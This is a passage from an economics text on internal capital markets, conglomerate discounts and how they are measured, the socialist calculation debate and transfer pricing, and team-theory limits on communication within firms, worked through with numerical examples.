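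Suppose that one firm owns both businesses. Its headquarters works with the two managers all year and knows which projects are good. It borrows the same 100 and spends all of it on the first division's projects, which return 150. The gain of 15 requires no extra borrowing, but it depends on headquarters having authority as well as knowledge. A bank that knew as much as headquarters could refuse to lend to the second company, but it could not take that company's cash and give it to the first.

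A chief executive who enjoys running a large company may invest too much overall. But she will generally prefer a valuable company to a worthless one of the same size, so she has reason to divide a given budget well among divisions. Scharfstein and Stein (2000) make this argument in *The Dark Side of Internal Capital Markets* before explaining how the allocation might still go wrong.

Stein's model also implies that an internal capital market can work better when headquarters oversees a small and focused set of projects, partly because similar projects are easier to rank. Suppose headquarters overrates every steel project by 10. It will value two steel projects worth 60 and 65 at 70 and 75, and will still choose the better one. But it will also wrongly prefer the second steel project to a film that it correctly values at 70.

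Moving money to better projects can weaken managers' incentives. *Reallocation of Corporate Resources and Managerial Incentives in Internal Capital Markets* (Brusco and Panunzi, 2005) models managers who value the funds they control. A manager who expects headquarters to move his division's profit elsewhere has less reason to earn it. The loss from reduced effort can exceed the gain from investing the money better, so a conglomerate may be worth less than its parts even if headquarters never picks a bad project. To preserve managers' incentives, headquarters would have to promise in advance to leave some of the money where it was earned, which is a version of Williamson's problem with selective intervention.

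### Why weak divisions may get too much

Many observers of conglomerates have made the opposite complaint, that strong divisions subsidize weak ones. Economists call this cross-subsidy, or sometimes "corporate socialism". The chief executive's self-interest alone can't easily explain it, because she has no obvious reason to prefer weak divisions to strong ones. Two theories published in 2000 trace it to the division managers.

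*The Cost of Diversity* (Rajan, Servaes and Zingales, 2000) examined power struggles between divisions. In its model, funds flow to the divisions with good opportunities if the divisions have similar resources and prospects, but may flow to the most inefficient division if they differ widely.

In a simplified example with invented numbers, each of two managers can choose a project that depends on the other's help, with the joint proceeds shared equally, or a safer project that earns only two-thirds as much but leaves nothing for the other to claim. If each would contribute 50 to the joint proceeds, both co-operate, because each receives 50 and would earn only 33 alone. If the strong division would contribute 90 and the weak one 10, the strong manager would receive 50 by co-operating and 60 by choosing the safer project. He therefore chooses the safer project, and the firm earns 60 + 10 =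 70 instead of 100.

Headquarters can improve on this by moving capital to the weak division, even though the capital earns less there. Suppose that after the transfer the strong division would contribute 70 and the weak one 25. The strong manager would receive 47.5 by co-operating and about 46.7 by protecting himself, so he co-operates and the firm earns 95. That is less than the 100 it could earn if he would co-operate unconditionally, but more than the 70 it would earn without the transfer. The subsidy is therefore the best headquarters can do for the owners, even though it looks wasteful.

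In Scharfstein and Stein's model, the chief executive serves the owners less well. A division manager can spend time making himself attractive to other employers, for example by accepting needless speaking engagements, and then demand a reward for staying. Managers of weak divisions do this more because they sacrifice less by neglecting their work and cannot expect a large budget if they stay. This explains only why they receive larger rewards, so Scharfstein and Stein also asked why the firm would reward them with capital when cash would do less damage.

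Suppose a strong division would produce 300 and a weak one 80 if headquarters divided the capital efficiently. Running a division is worth a tenth of its output to its manager. The weak division's manager has an outside offer worth 12 to him, but staying is worth only 8. The chief executive can keep him by paying him 4 in cash or by giving his division enough extra capital to raise its output to 120, which makes staying worth 12. Giving it the extra capital lowers the strong division's output to 240, but staying is still worth 24 to that division's manager and he has no better offer, so she does not have to compensate him.

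The firm's total output falls by 20, so its investors would much rather have paid the 4 in cash. But the chief executive could spend that cash on travel or other comforts, so paying it would cost her 4. If she personally gains only a twentieth of the firm's output, the lost output costs her 1, so she pays with capital. She would pay with cash if her share of the output were more than a fifth.

If both divisions were weak, a chief executive who took capital from one manager to satisfy the other would then have to compensate the first as well. She would instead pay both in cash and invest efficiently. Scharfstein and Stein, like Rajan and colleagues, therefore expect the worst investment decisions in firms whose divisions are very unequal.

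### Evidence of cross-subsidies

The collapse in oil prices in 1986 provided a natural test because many oil companies also owned businesses that had little to do with oil, whose prospects should not have suffered. Lamont (1997), in *Cash Flow and Investment*, found that the companies cut investment in these businesses significantly relative to their industry medians. The cuts were concentrated in units that the rest of the company had subsidized in 1985. Lamont concluded that the parts of a corporation depend on one another for finance, and that a loss of cash in one part reduces investment in the others.

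The economist Calvin Schnure disputed Lamont's explanation, which requires the companies to have run short of money. *Internal Capital Markets and Investment* (Schnure 1997) found that cash flow rose at six of the 26 companies. DuPont cut capital spending by $309 million even though its cash flow increased by more than $750 million. Seven others cut spending by far more than their cash flow fell. As a group, the companies increased their holdings of cash and securities by more than 25 percent, to $31.5 billion, and more than half bought back their own shares.

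Schnure also questioned whether the non-oil units had been investing too much before the crash. In 1985, five of the 39 units, or 13 percent, had invested more than their pre-tax income, compared with 69 percent of other companies in the same industries.

These figures make it unlikely that most of the companies cut investment because they could not afford it, but they do not explain why the non-oil units cut more than their competitors. Headquarters may have ordered cuts everywhere when its main business was in trouble, or used the crash to stop favouring certain units. Either would mean that a division's budget depended on more than its own prospects, which is the part of Lamont's finding that matters most for theories of cross-subsidy.

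Broader studies found the pattern that those theories predict. In *The Dark Side of Internal Capital Markets II*, Scharfstein (1998) examined how 165 conglomerates invested in 1979. He judged an industry's investment opportunities by Tobin's Q, the market value of its companies relative to the cost of their assets. Compared with independent companies in the same industry, divisions in high-Q manufacturing industries tended to invest less, and those in low-Q manufacturing industries tended to invest more. This tendency was stronger where managers owned little of the company, as Scharfstein and Stein's model would suggest.

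Using data on American firms from 1979 to 1993, Rajan and colleagues found that diversified firms misallocated investment, and did so more when their divisions' opportunities differed more. Investors also placed a lower value on the firms that misallocated most.

However, a division may differ from the independent companies that researchers compare it with. In a 1999 paper, Judith Chevalier examined pairs of companies before they merged and found that their investment already showed patterns that other researchers had attributed to cross-subsidy, though the companies could not yet have been subsidizing each other. Some of the evidence for corporate socialism may therefore reflect the kind of business that conglomerates buy.

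### How researchers calculate the discount

If conglomerates waste capital, investors should pay less for them than for similar specialized firms. The conglomerate discount measures this difference. Nobody can observe the market value of a division directly, because investors cannot buy shares in it. Berger and Ofek (1995), in *Diversifications Effect on Firm Value*, estimated what each division would be worth alone. The usual version of their method takes the median ratio of market value to sales among specialized firms in the division's industry, multiplies it by the division's sales, and adds up the results. The excess value of the conglomerate is then

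ln(actual value / imputed value)

where the actual value is the market value of the shares plus the book value of the debt. A negative figure is a discount.

*Does Corporate Diversification Destroy Value?* (Graham, Lemmon and Wolf, 2000) gives the example of a conglomerate with sales of 100 in one industry and 65 in another. The market values the whole firm at 185.

| Division | Sales | Value per unit of sales at the median specialized firm | Imputed value |
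|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | 1.15 | 115.00 |
| Second | 65 | 1.25 | 81.25 |
| Total | 165 | | 196.25 |

The excess value is ln(185 / 196.25), or about −6 percent.

Larry Lang and René Stulz reported in 1994 that diversified American firms had a lower Tobin's Q than comparable specialized firms. Berger and Ofek estimated the average loss of value at 13 to 15 percent in 1986–1991. They found a smaller loss when the divisions were in related industries, and attributed part of the loss to overinvestment and cross-subsidies between divisions. According to Graham and colleagues, diversified firms had lost more than $800 billion of value in 1995 when measured by the standard methods.

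In a later paper quoted by Villalonga (2004), Berger and Ofek wrote that the average diversified firm "destroyed" about 15 percent of the value of its businesses. The calculation alone does not show that diversification destroyed value. A conglomerate might be worth less than its benchmark because diversification harmed it, because its businesses were already worth less, or because the benchmark was wrong. Investors may also demand a higher return from conglomerates, which lowers the firms' price even if they run their businesses equally well. Owen Lamont and Christopher Polk traced about a third of the discount to this cause, according to Graham and colleagues.

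### Businesses that were already cheap

The example's two divisions had been separate companies, with market values of 115 and 70. The second had sales of 65, so it was already worth about 15 percent less than its benchmark before the merger. Combining it with the first company, which was fairly valued, produced a 6 percent discount without changing their total value.

Graham and colleagues then looked at 286 real acquisitions between 1980 and 1995. The buyers' excess value fell by about 6 percent over the two years around the purchase, mostly because the companies they bought had already been trading about 9 percent below their benchmarks. In a second sample, of specialized firms that began to report additional lines of business, excess value fell from about zero to −13 percent, and buying cheap units explained about half of this drop. Graham and colleagues acknowledged that the other half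 might be a real cost of diversification. Firms that added lines through internal growth, or merely changed how they reported their business, showed no discount.

The buyers may also have differed from other firms before they diversified. José Campa and Simi Kedia argued in 2002 that firms choose to diversify for reasons that also affect their value. For example, a tobacco company with few good projects left has more reason to enter the food business than a software company whose market is doubling every year. The tobacco company would have a low value whether it diversified or not. Campa and Kedia found that the evidence for a discount disappeared once they accounted for this choice.

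Their result depends on how well a statistical model can represent a firm's reasons for diversifying. Villalonga had reached a similar conclusion in another 2004 paper by matching firms that diversified with firms that had seemed equally likely to do so. Hund, Monk and Tice (2024) repeated her analysis with a much larger sample in *The Berger–Ofek Diversification Discount Is Just Poor Firm Matching*, and the discount remained almost unchanged. They think the discount comes from the benchmark itself.

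### Problems with the benchmark

Specialized firms are usually smaller and younger than conglomerates. Small, young firms tend to have high market values relative to their sales because investors expect some of them to grow rapidly. Hund and colleagues gave the example of a firm with $400 million in sales, divided equally between two industries. Companies with sales of about $400 million have an average market value of 1.60 times sales, compared with 1.78 times for those with about $200 million. Comparing the large firm with two firms half its size therefore produces a discount of 10.7 percent, whatever its divisions do. The mismatch is greater in real data, where conglomerates are on average about 15 times as large and three and a half times as old as the specialized firms used as their benchmarks.

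Hund and colleagues tested this explanation by replacing each conglomerate with a specialized firm of similar size and comparing that firm with specialized firms as small as the conglomerate's divisions. The replacements showed a discount of 10.6 percent, although they were not diversified. The conglomerates showed a larger discount in this test, 15.2 percent, but the difference came mainly from very small conglomerates and was not statistically significant among firms with sales above $250 million.

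The standard method gives a discount of 11.5 percent for 1977–2016, close to the earlier estimates. When Hund and colleagues instead matched firms by sales and age, they found a premium, which became statistically insignificant once they controlled for other characteristics. The results were similar when they also matched firms by broad industry, which their main version ignores. This check seems important because a supermarket and a drug company with the same sales may have very different values. Daily share prices also supported matching by size and age, because a conglomerate's returns moved more closely with those of firms of its own size and age than with those of its industry benchmarks.

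In *Is There a Diversification Discount?*, Zhou built imaginary conglomerates from randomly chosen specialized firms. These also showed strong effects of the measurement method, although no real diversification could have caused them.

Companies have some freedom in deciding what to report as a separate line of business, so Villalonga used Census Bureau records of individual establishments instead. Diversified firms in the sample traded at a premium by this measure, though the same firms' own reports gave a discount.

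Merger accounting can also lower a conglomerate's Tobin's Q. Suppose two companies each have assets recorded at 100 and a market value of 150, so that Q is 1.5. One buys the other with its own shares and records the acquired assets at the purchase price of 150. The combined company is still worth 300, but its recorded assets are now 250, so its Q is 1.2. Conglomerates tend to buy more companies than specialized firms do, so the bias affects them more. Cláudia Custódio made this argument in a 2014 paper, which her university, Nova SBE, describes in *When comparing apples to oranges leads to a measured diversification discount*. Her argument weakens estimates based on recorded assets, such as Lang and Stulz's, but not those based on sales, which accountants do not revalue after a merger.

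Altieri (2023), in *Survival and value*, pointed out that if one kind of firm is less likely to fail, its survivors will look cheap by comparison, because failed firms drop out of the data. Suppose conglomerates and specialized firms are both worth 100 on average when founded. A fifth of the specialized firms then become worthless and fail, leaving survivors worth 125 on average, while every conglomerate survives and their average stays at 100. A researcher who compares the survivors will find a 20 percent conglomerate discount, even though both kinds of firm were equally good investments.

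Hund and colleagues' explanation weakens the original finding the most, because it applies to the sales-based method and accounts for most of the discount. But it does not cover banks and insurers, which both they and Berger and Ofek left out. In *Is There a Diversification Discount in Financial Conglomerates?*, Laeven and Levine found that investors valued financial firms with several activities below what separate specialists would have been worth. They thought conflicts of interest inside these firms were a plausible cause.

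### When outside finance is scarce

Winner-picking is worth more when good projects cannot get money elsewhere. The financial crisis of 2007–2009 made borrowing difficult for many sound companies, and Venkat Kuppuswamy and Belén Villalonga reported in 2016 that the value of diversified firms rose relative to specialized ones. Hund and colleagues found the same rise with both the standard measure and their own, which is based on size and age. But by the standard measure, diversified firms' relative value was highest around 1999–2000, when companies could raise money easily, which is hard to reconcile with the theory. By Hund and colleagues' measure, it was lowest during that boom and highest at the depth of the recession.

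The rise might come from easier borrowing from outsiders in a crisis rather than from moving money between divisions, since a firm with several sources of income is less likely to default. But in the model that Dai, Giroud and colleagues present in *A Q Theory of Internal Capital Markets*, diversification can reduce a firm's value when cash is short. The firm may sell even a productive division to raise cash, and diversification makes that sale more costly.

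In many poorer countries, finance is always scarce. Banks may lend mainly to firms they already know, and outside investors may not trust a new company's accounts or expect a court to protect them. Business groups can use the profits of an old company to start a new one. These groups are sets of legally separate companies under common control, often by a family. Tarun Khanna and Krishna Palepu reported in 2000 that Indian group companies performed worse as their group's diversification increased, but only up to a certain point, after which performance improved. Companies in the most diversified groups did better than independent ones. A controlling family can also move money out of companies in which outsiders own most of the shares, so an internal capital market that benefits the group need not benefit every investor.

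*Southeast Asia conglomerates enter a new era of reinvention* (Bain & Company, 2026) reported that the region's conglomerates returned less to shareholders on average than specialized companies, while the best of them returned 20 percent a year. Bain is a consultancy that sells advice to such companies, and comparing shareholder returns cannot separate the effect of diversification from that of the industries the companies are in.

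Recent American evidence is mixed. *Everything Everywhere All at Once*, by the investment manager Research Affiliates, describes Alphabet, Amazon, Apple and Microsoft as conglomerates that make up about 20 percent of the market value of large American companies. Investors evidently value these four highly, but they are among the most successful companies in the world, so they are weak evidence of how diversification affects an ordinary firm. In March 2026, Bloomberg's *Breakup Stocks Outpace the S&P 500 With Conglomerates Lagging* reported that an index of companies split off from larger firms was beating the S&P 500 by the widest margin since 2020. But a few exceptional shares, such as the memory maker Sandisk's, produced much of the gain. Hund and colleagues' estimate of roughly zero is a better guide to the average firm, though their data end in 2016.

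### What this implies for a firm's scope

Even if the average discount is zero, a firm could still lose value by adding some businesses. Companies choose which industries to enter, and those that would manage a second business badly may never buy one. Scharfstein and Stein expected investors to break up the firms that allocate capital worst, removing them from the average. Firms that follow Coase's rule should also usually be worth at least as much as their parts, even if there is a definite limit to scope. Graham and colleagues noted that share prices tend to rise when companies announce that they will narrow their business, which suggests that some had expanded past that limit.

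Theories of cross-subsidy also predict a different kind of limit from Coase's, because the loss depends on how unequal the divisions are. A firm with twenty evenly matched divisions might invest well, while a firm with one strong and one weak division might invest poorly. The loss would rise as the firm grew only if each new business differed more from the existing ones. Coase expected variety to increase as firms grew, but a firm can postpone this for as long as it finds related businesses to enter.

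## Dispersed knowledge and the need for market prices

Managers at headquarters who want to give more money to the best divisions have to know which ones those are. They usually judge divisions by profit, but when one division supplies another, the profit of each depends on the price the supplier charges. Someone in the firm has to choose that price, because competition doesn't set it as it would between separate firms. The argument over whether anyone could choose such prices well began among economists debating socialism, under which the state would own every factory.

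In *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth* (1920), the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises argued that a socialist state could not make rational decisions about production. The Polish economist Oskar Lange published the best-known reply in 1936–37. In this socialist calculation debate, critics of planning made three separate claims, which later accounts often merge. The first is that planning a whole economy takes too much calculation. The second is that planners cannot collect much of the knowledge they need because it is local, unspoken or soon out of date. The third is that some of the facts they need do not exist until people trade and compete. Faster computers would help with the calculation but would not supply the missing knowledge or prices.

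### The size of the calculation

By 1908, Vilfredo Pareto and Enrico Barone had described a whole economy as a set of equations for supply and demand. If planners knew what people wanted and what every factory could make, they could in principle solve the equations to find out what to produce. Friedrich Hayek and Lionel Robbins objected in the 1930s that planners could not get this information, and that even with it they would need years to compute millions of prices.

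Lange answered that nobody had to solve the equations. In his scheme the state owns the factories, but people buy consumer goods freely. A planning board announces a price for each input and tells managers to use the cheapest methods and to expand output until one more unit costs as much to make as it sells for. If steel runs short, the board raises its price, and if steel piles up, the board lowers it. Peter Klein's *Economic Calculation and the Limits of Organization* (1996) quotes a later essay in which Lange thought computers had made even this trial and error unnecessary, because they would solve the equations in less than a second.

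Soviet planners found the calculation difficult. The economist Nikolai Fedorenko joked that, even with computers, planners would need 30,000 years to finish a detailed and consistent plan for the following year. Yuri Maltsev repeated the joke in his foreword to the 1990 edition of Mises's essay. But if computers doubled in speed every two years, they would cut the 30,000 years to one in about three decades. The size of the calculation is therefore the weakest of the objections to planning.

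### Knowledge that is hard to send

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) drew attention to knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place". A shipper earns a living by knowing which steamers are about to sail half empty, and an estate agent by knowing about opportunities that may be gone next week. Hayek argued that such knowledge cannot reach a central authority as statistics, because statistics lump together things that differ in place or quality. For example, knowing that a country has 10,000 tonnes of unused shipping space does not help a merchant who needs to send 50 tonnes from Lisbon on Thursday.

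Hayek concluded that decisions should be left to the people who know the local circumstances. But those people also need to know something about the rest of the economy, and prices provide that information in a compact form. Users of tin economize when its price rises, without needing to know whether a mine has closed or somebody has found a new use for the metal.

Lange reasonably answered that his managers would also decide on the spot, and that the board would need to know only which goods were running short. Hayek replied in 1940 that somebody would have to check the managers' work. As Jacek Kochanowicz explains in his introduction to Mises's essay, inspectors would have to compare each manager's costs with those he could have achieved by other methods. To do that properly, they would need much of the manager's local knowledge. A private owner does not need an inspector, because he loses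 his own money if he chooses an expensive method.

### Facts that trade creates

Mises's objection would apply even if every manager were honest and the board knew everything that engineers and local managers could tell it. He imagined a state deciding whether to build a railway. The line would save labour and coal on transport but use up iron, machinery and other labour. To compare what the line would save with what it would use up, the state needs a common unit. In a market economy that unit is money, and the price of iron roughly reflects what other users would pay for it. Mises argued that if one owner holds all the iron, nobody bids for it and it has no price.

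Mises considered using hours of labour instead of market prices. Suppose two products each take ten hours in total. The first takes eight hours of direct work and two units of a raw material, each of which took an hour to extract. The second takes nine hours of direct work and one unit. The first uses twice as much of the material, which matters if the material is scarce, but the totals in hours don't reflect this difference.

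In a 1968 lecture, Hayek described competition as a way of discovering facts that would otherwise remain unknown. For example, nobody knows how cheaply a shoe can be made until rival shoemakers have tried to undercut one another. Austrian-school economists still disagree about whether Mises and Hayek made the same argument against socialist planning. Salerno, in *Why a Socialist Economy Is "Impossible"*, insists that Mises meant such planning was literally impossible, not just that planners would lack decentralized knowledge.

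Lange replied that a price works if it balances supply and demand, no matter who sets it. This seems right for a familiar good such as iron, which many factories use every day. It is less convincing for things nobody has made yet. A planning board can see that steel is running short, but it cannot learn from shortages that a factory for a product not yet invented would be worth the money. According to Klein, this was Mises's main answer to Lange. Mises argued that a state can instruct managers to follow rules about costs but cannot ask people to "play speculation and investment" with money that is not theirs.

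The Soviet economy lasted for about seventy years, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that planning without market prices is impossible. Mises replied that Soviet planners could consult foreign prices. Klein also quotes the economist Richard Ericson, who observed that the Soviet system worked best when it was catching up, since planners could then copy a working model from abroad. However, planners could not have used foreign prices to value a half-built dam in Siberia. The Soviet record suggests that the lack of market prices made planning less effective rather than impossible, and that the harm was greatest where planners had nothing to copy.

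### Moving the knowledge or moving the decision

Firms face Hayek's problem on a smaller scale. Jensen and Meckling (1992), in *Specific and General Knowledge, and Organizational Structure*, called knowledge specific if it is hard to transfer and general if it is easy to transfer. They counted knowledge as transferred only when the recipient understands it well enough to act on it, so buying a physics textbook does not transfer physics to the buyer.

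A fact can be hard to pass on even if it fits in one sentence. A shop manager could easily tell head office that the local school has changed the colour of its uniform coat, but she would have to know in advance that this detail would matter. Otherwise head office can be sure of getting it only by collecting everything she knows about the town, most of which it will never use.

A firm can send the knowledge to the person who decides, or give the decision to the person who knows. Jensen and Meckling pointed out that delegating in this way creates agency costs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chain has to decide how many coats each shop will order:

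| Who decides | Cost of poor information | Agency cost | Total per shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head office | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Regional manager | 60 | 15 | 75 |
| Shop manager | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Sales assistant | 20 | 70 | 90 |

The shop manager should decide. If a new computer system cut head office's information cost to 40, head office should take the decision back. Jensen and Meckling described how Mrs. Fields, a chain of cookie shops, used computers to direct its shops almost hour by hour. Technology can also shift decisions to local managers. The department store J.C. Penney used closed-circuit television to show goods to its local managers, who then chose what would sell in their own towns.

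Markets move decisions to the people with the relevant knowledge more or less automatically, because someone who knows a better use for a machine can buy it. An employee who knows a better use for her employer's machine cannot sell it and keep the money. The firm therefore has to decide who controls what, and then measure and reward the results.

Jensen and Meckling called strategic planning, as General Electric once practised it, a private version of central planning. A head-office staff set targets for each division and judged its managers by how closely they met those targets. Jensen and Meckling thought the failure of many such staffs in American companies was consistent with the need for specific knowledge, though they relied on articles in the business press rather than a systematic comparison of firms.

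They also stated that the combined cost of poor information and conflicting interests generally rises with a firm's size, but they did not show that it rises faster than the firm grows. Local knowledge is a strong reason to delegate decisions, but it limits a firm's size only if those decisions become harder to coordinate as the firm grows. Prices are one way to coordinate them.

### A refinery that buys from its own wells

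Suppose an oil company owns some wells and a refinery. Pumping crude oil costs an average of $55 a barrel. The refinery spends $20 on processing each barrel and sells the products for $85, so crude is worth $65 to it. Other refineries pay $70. The company's profit per barrel then divides as follows, depending on what the wells charge the refinery:

| Transfer price | Wells' profit | Refinery's profit | Company's profit |
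|---|---|---|---|
| $70 (market price) | $15 | −$5 | $10 |
| $60.50 (cost plus 10 percent) | $5.50 | $4.50 | $10 |
| $55 (average cost) | $0 | $10 | $10 |

At the market price, the refinery shows a loss of $5 a barrel. The loss is real because the company earns $10 by refining a barrel of its crude and would earn $15 by selling it. The refinery should become more efficient or close.

Now suppose the company buys every other well and refinery. A barrel may still be worth $70 in one of its other plants, but no plant has to bid for it, so headquarters has to choose the transfer price. If it chooses cost plus 10 percent, the refinery looks profitable and may get money to expand. The company earns $10 on the barrel at any transfer price, so the mistake doesn't show up in its overall accounts.

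Mises noticed in 1920 that the branches of a large enterprise can keep meaningful accounts only because markets price what they use. The American economist Murray Rothbard argued in 1962 that this limits firm size, because a firm needs an outside market for everything its divisions sell to one another. In his view, a firm can therefore never become both the only producer and the only user of such a good. A small market would be enough, as long as at least one other producer sold the good. Rothbard wrote in 1976 that "no One Big Firm could own or control the entire economy", whether a revolution or a series of voluntary mergers had created it.

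Klein argues that Rothbard's explanation supplies the upper bound on firm size that modern theories of the firm lack. In his later post about Google, he still preferred it to Williamson's explanation, that headquarters cannot credibly promise to leave its divisions alone. Rothbard's limit, unlike Williamson's, would apply even if everybody trusted headquarters.

Taken literally, Rothbard's rule is false. A car factory's press shop may make body panels that fit only that factory's cars, so the firm is their only producer and only user. Baldenius (2008), in *Internal Pricing*, notes that arrangements with one internal seller and one internal buyer are common, and that firms often make an input themselves because no good market for it exists. Such a carmaker survives because it buys steel and sells cars at market prices, so it can tell whether the whole process is profitable even if it cannot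 value each stage. It can also ask an outside manufacturer what it would charge for the panels.

Many things lack a price even in a market economy. *Economic Calculation and the Organization of Markets* (2018) argues that calculation would be no problem if transactions cost nothing, and that transaction costs limit the scope of calculation. This better fits a milder version of Rothbard's argument, in which each missing price makes a firm's decisions somewhat less accurate and the errors grow as more prices disappear. Klein infers that firms with market-based transfer prices should do better in the long run than firms that set or negotiate their own, but in 1996 he found little empirical work on the question.

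### Hirshleifer's rule and where the costs come from

Hirshleifer (1956), in *On the Economics of Transfer Pricing*, proposed a way to set prices between a firm's divisions without an outside market. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Use Weighted Averages to Determine Transfer Pricing*, his standard answer is to charge the market price if there is one and otherwise the supplying division's marginal cost, the cost of producing one more unit.

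In the oil example, suppose the company pumps its easiest oil first. The first barrel each day costs $40 to pump, and the cost rises by $2 with every further thousand barrels. The most valuable use of crude in the company's plants is worth $100 a barrel, and the value of further barrels falls by $2 per thousand. At 15,000 barrels a day, the next barrel costs $70 to pump and is worth $70. Headquarters can therefore calculate the lost market price exactly, provided it knows both sets of figures.

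Baldenius considers the rule of limited practical value because headquarters typically lacks the information to work out each product's marginal cost. It has to ask the supplying division, which often inflates its figures. If the manager of the wells adds $12 to every cost he reports, the calculated price rises to $76 and output falls to 12,000 barrels. His division's daily profit rises from $225,000 to $288,000, while the company's falls from $450,000 to $432,000.

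Average cost is easier to find in the accounts, and *On the manipulation of transfer prices in a static environment* (Bonin, 1978) reported that both Western corporations and planned economies generally used some form of it. But if headquarters charged the average cost of $55, the plants would ask for 22,500 barrels a day, the last of which would cost $85 to pump and be worth only $55.

Headquarters can also let the divisions negotiate prices. Baldenius finds that this often works better than cost-based pricing when there is no outside market, even though haggling takes time and each side may hold up the other after the other has invested. His simplest model assumes that the two managers know each other's costs, but he points out that this makes it hard to explain why headquarters does not know them too.

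Alternatively, headquarters could copy Lange's planning board by announcing a price and raising it whenever the plants' managers ask for more crude than the wells' managers offer. This would work well if many managers each ran a few wells, but a single manager running them all could hold back crude to push up the price.

Most of these difficulties are agency problems. If the manager of the wells were honest and knew his costs, he would report them correctly and Hirshleifer's rule would give $70. But his costs are largely what the company pays for steel pipe, drilling rigs and engineers. These have market prices if the company buys them from outsiders, but if it also owns the steelworks and the rig-maker, the prices of pipe and rigs are internal too, and depend on the internal prices of iron ore and electricity. An honest manager in a company that owned everything could report how many tonnes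 of pipe he used, but not what the pipe was worth elsewhere. Headquarters would have to work out all the prices together, the task Lange gave his planning board.

### Giant firms that plan

Very large firms seem to refute the case against planning, because they move enormous quantities of goods by instruction. In 1991, Herbert Simon imagined a Martian looking at the Earth through a telescope that showed organizations as green areas and market transactions as red lines between them. The Martian would see mostly green, and might be surprised to hear people call this a market economy. In *The People's Republic of Walmart* (2019), Leigh Phillips and Michal Rozworski argued that companies such as Walmart and Amazon already show that planning can work on a vast scale.

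These companies show that a central office can do an immense amount of calculation and collect much useful information from thousands of sites. They are weaker evidence against Mises, because they plan with prices set by other people's trading. Walmart buys from suppliers who could sell elsewhere, hires workers who could take other jobs, and can see what its rivals charge. Mises made the same point in 1920 about state-owned enterprises in Germany and its neighbours, which he called an oasis of socialism in a society that still traded for money. Hayek observed that even a large, highly mechanized plant depends on the market for roof tiles, stationery and countless other things it cannot make itself.

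A few market transactions can provide prices for a much larger volume of internal work, so the size of Simon's green areas does not show that the red lines are unimportant. An oil company that pumps a tenth of the world's crude can use the market price to value every barrel it sends to its own refineries.

For the same reason, though, the need for prices does very little to limit firms of today's size. A supermarket chain that grows from 5 to 10 percent of a country's grocery sales does not eliminate the market for milk, lorries or shop assistants. Rothbard's condition would even allow an economy of two firms, each owning half of every industry, as long as they sold goods to each other. Prices in such an economy would depend heavily on how well each firm bargained, so they would be a poor guide to what anything was worth. But even the largest existing company is far smaller than the size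 at which calculation fails. To explain why firms stop growing long before that point, economists need a cost that rises while outside prices are still plentiful.

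## Limits on communication and attention when everyone shares a goal

Large firms could become less efficient even if their staff never shirked, lobbied or hid anything, because people need time to read reports and pass on what they know. Economists study this possibility with team theory, which Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner set out in a 1972 book. Radner (2018) defined a team as decision-makers who share interests and beliefs but control different decisions, possibly with different information. The economist Theodore Groves noted that a standard team problem has no incentive problem because the members have no conflict of interest. Any remaining inefficiency must come from what members don't know or can't tell one another in time.

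Suppose a depot manager and a shop manager both want their firm to do well. The depot sends goods to the shop on half of all days. Each delivery is worth 100 if someone unloads it at once and nothing otherwise. Unloaders cost 40 a day. If the shop manager books them every day, the firm earns an average of 50 − 40 = 10 a day. If the depot manager tells her each morning whether goods are coming, she can book unloaders only when she needs them, and the average rises to 30. But if writing and reading the daily message takes time worth 25, the average falls to 5, and the firm does better without the message. The unloaders will then be idle half the time, even though both managers are doing what is best for the firm.

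### Who talks to whom

A group of *n* people who all talk to one another has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 links. Ten people have 45 links, while 1,000 people have 499,500, and each must keep up with 999 colleagues. Sending all messages through one person cuts the number of links to 999. But if everyone else sends that person a daily report that takes five minutes to read, reading one day's reports takes about 83 hours.

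Faster mail would not help someone who already receives more information than she can process. Dessein and Galeotti quote Herbert Simon's 1971 remark that "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". Radner (1996), in *Bounded Rationality, Indeterminacy, and the Theory of the Firm*, observed that it had become much easier and cheaper to send memos than to process them. He estimated that more than a third of employees in American firms, and perhaps as many as half, processed information or supported those who did.

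### How long it takes to combine reports

The hub can hire assistants to share the reading, but someone still has to combine what they learn. Radner (1993), in *The Organization of Decentralized Information Processing*, modelled managers as information processors with limited capacity. He judged a network by how many managers it used and how long it took to turn incoming information into a decision.

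Suppose 1,024 shops each report their sales, and a clerk can combine two reports in one step. A single clerk needs 1,023 steps to reach a total. If 512 clerks work at the same time, they have 512 subtotals after one step, 256 after two and the total after ten. Hiring more clerks would not speed this up, because each step can at best halve the number of reports.

Radner called this the "iron law of delay". However many processors a firm uses, the delay increases without limit as the problem grows, but it increases slowly. A firm with 2,048 shops needs only one more step, and a firm with a million needs about 20. If each step were a simple addition on a computer, the difference would be too small to notice.

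Van Zandt and Radner (1999), in *Real-Time Decentralized Information Processing and Returns to Scale*, argue that the numbers managers process in their model stand for much harder material. Managers have to read long reports, check them, draw conclusions and explain them to others, so a step might take days. Nicholas Kaldor had argued in 1934 that co-ordination limits a firm's size because every decision must "pass through a single brain". Van Zandt and Radner's model shows that a limit can remain even when many managers share the work.

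Delay matters only if conditions change. If customers bought the same amount every week, even a very slow head office would eventually find the right level of output and could then keep to it.

### When delay makes a large firm worse

Suppose a chain of bakeries bakes all its bread in one plant and decides each day how much to make. Sales in each town rise and fall independently of sales elsewhere, and the chain's loss is the square of its forecasting error. A chain that always baked the same amount would lose 100 per shop on average. Using sales figures *d* days old reduces the loss to 100 × (1 − 0.81^*d*). A single shop can use yesterday's figures, but a chain needs another day for each step in combining reports.

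| Shops | Age of the sales figures | Loss per shop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 day | 19 |
| 16 | 5 days | 65 |
| 1,024 | 11 days | 90 |
| Any number | Figures not used | 100 |

If the chain could use yesterday's figures from every shop, the loss would be 19 per shop at any size, because independent errors partly cancel out. The larger chain's disadvantage therefore comes entirely from delay. Van Zandt and Radner proved that, in cases like this, as the firm grows, its cost per unit approaches the cost of using no information, which limits how large an efficient firm can be.

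A large chain can make a forecast without waiting for all its reports by combining recent figures from a few shops with older figures from the rest. But if clerks combine reports two at a time, a forecast can use at most 16 figures that are five days old or newer, whether the chain has 16 shops or 1,024. Once a forecast reaches that limit, adding a recent figure from one town means leaving out a recent figure from another.

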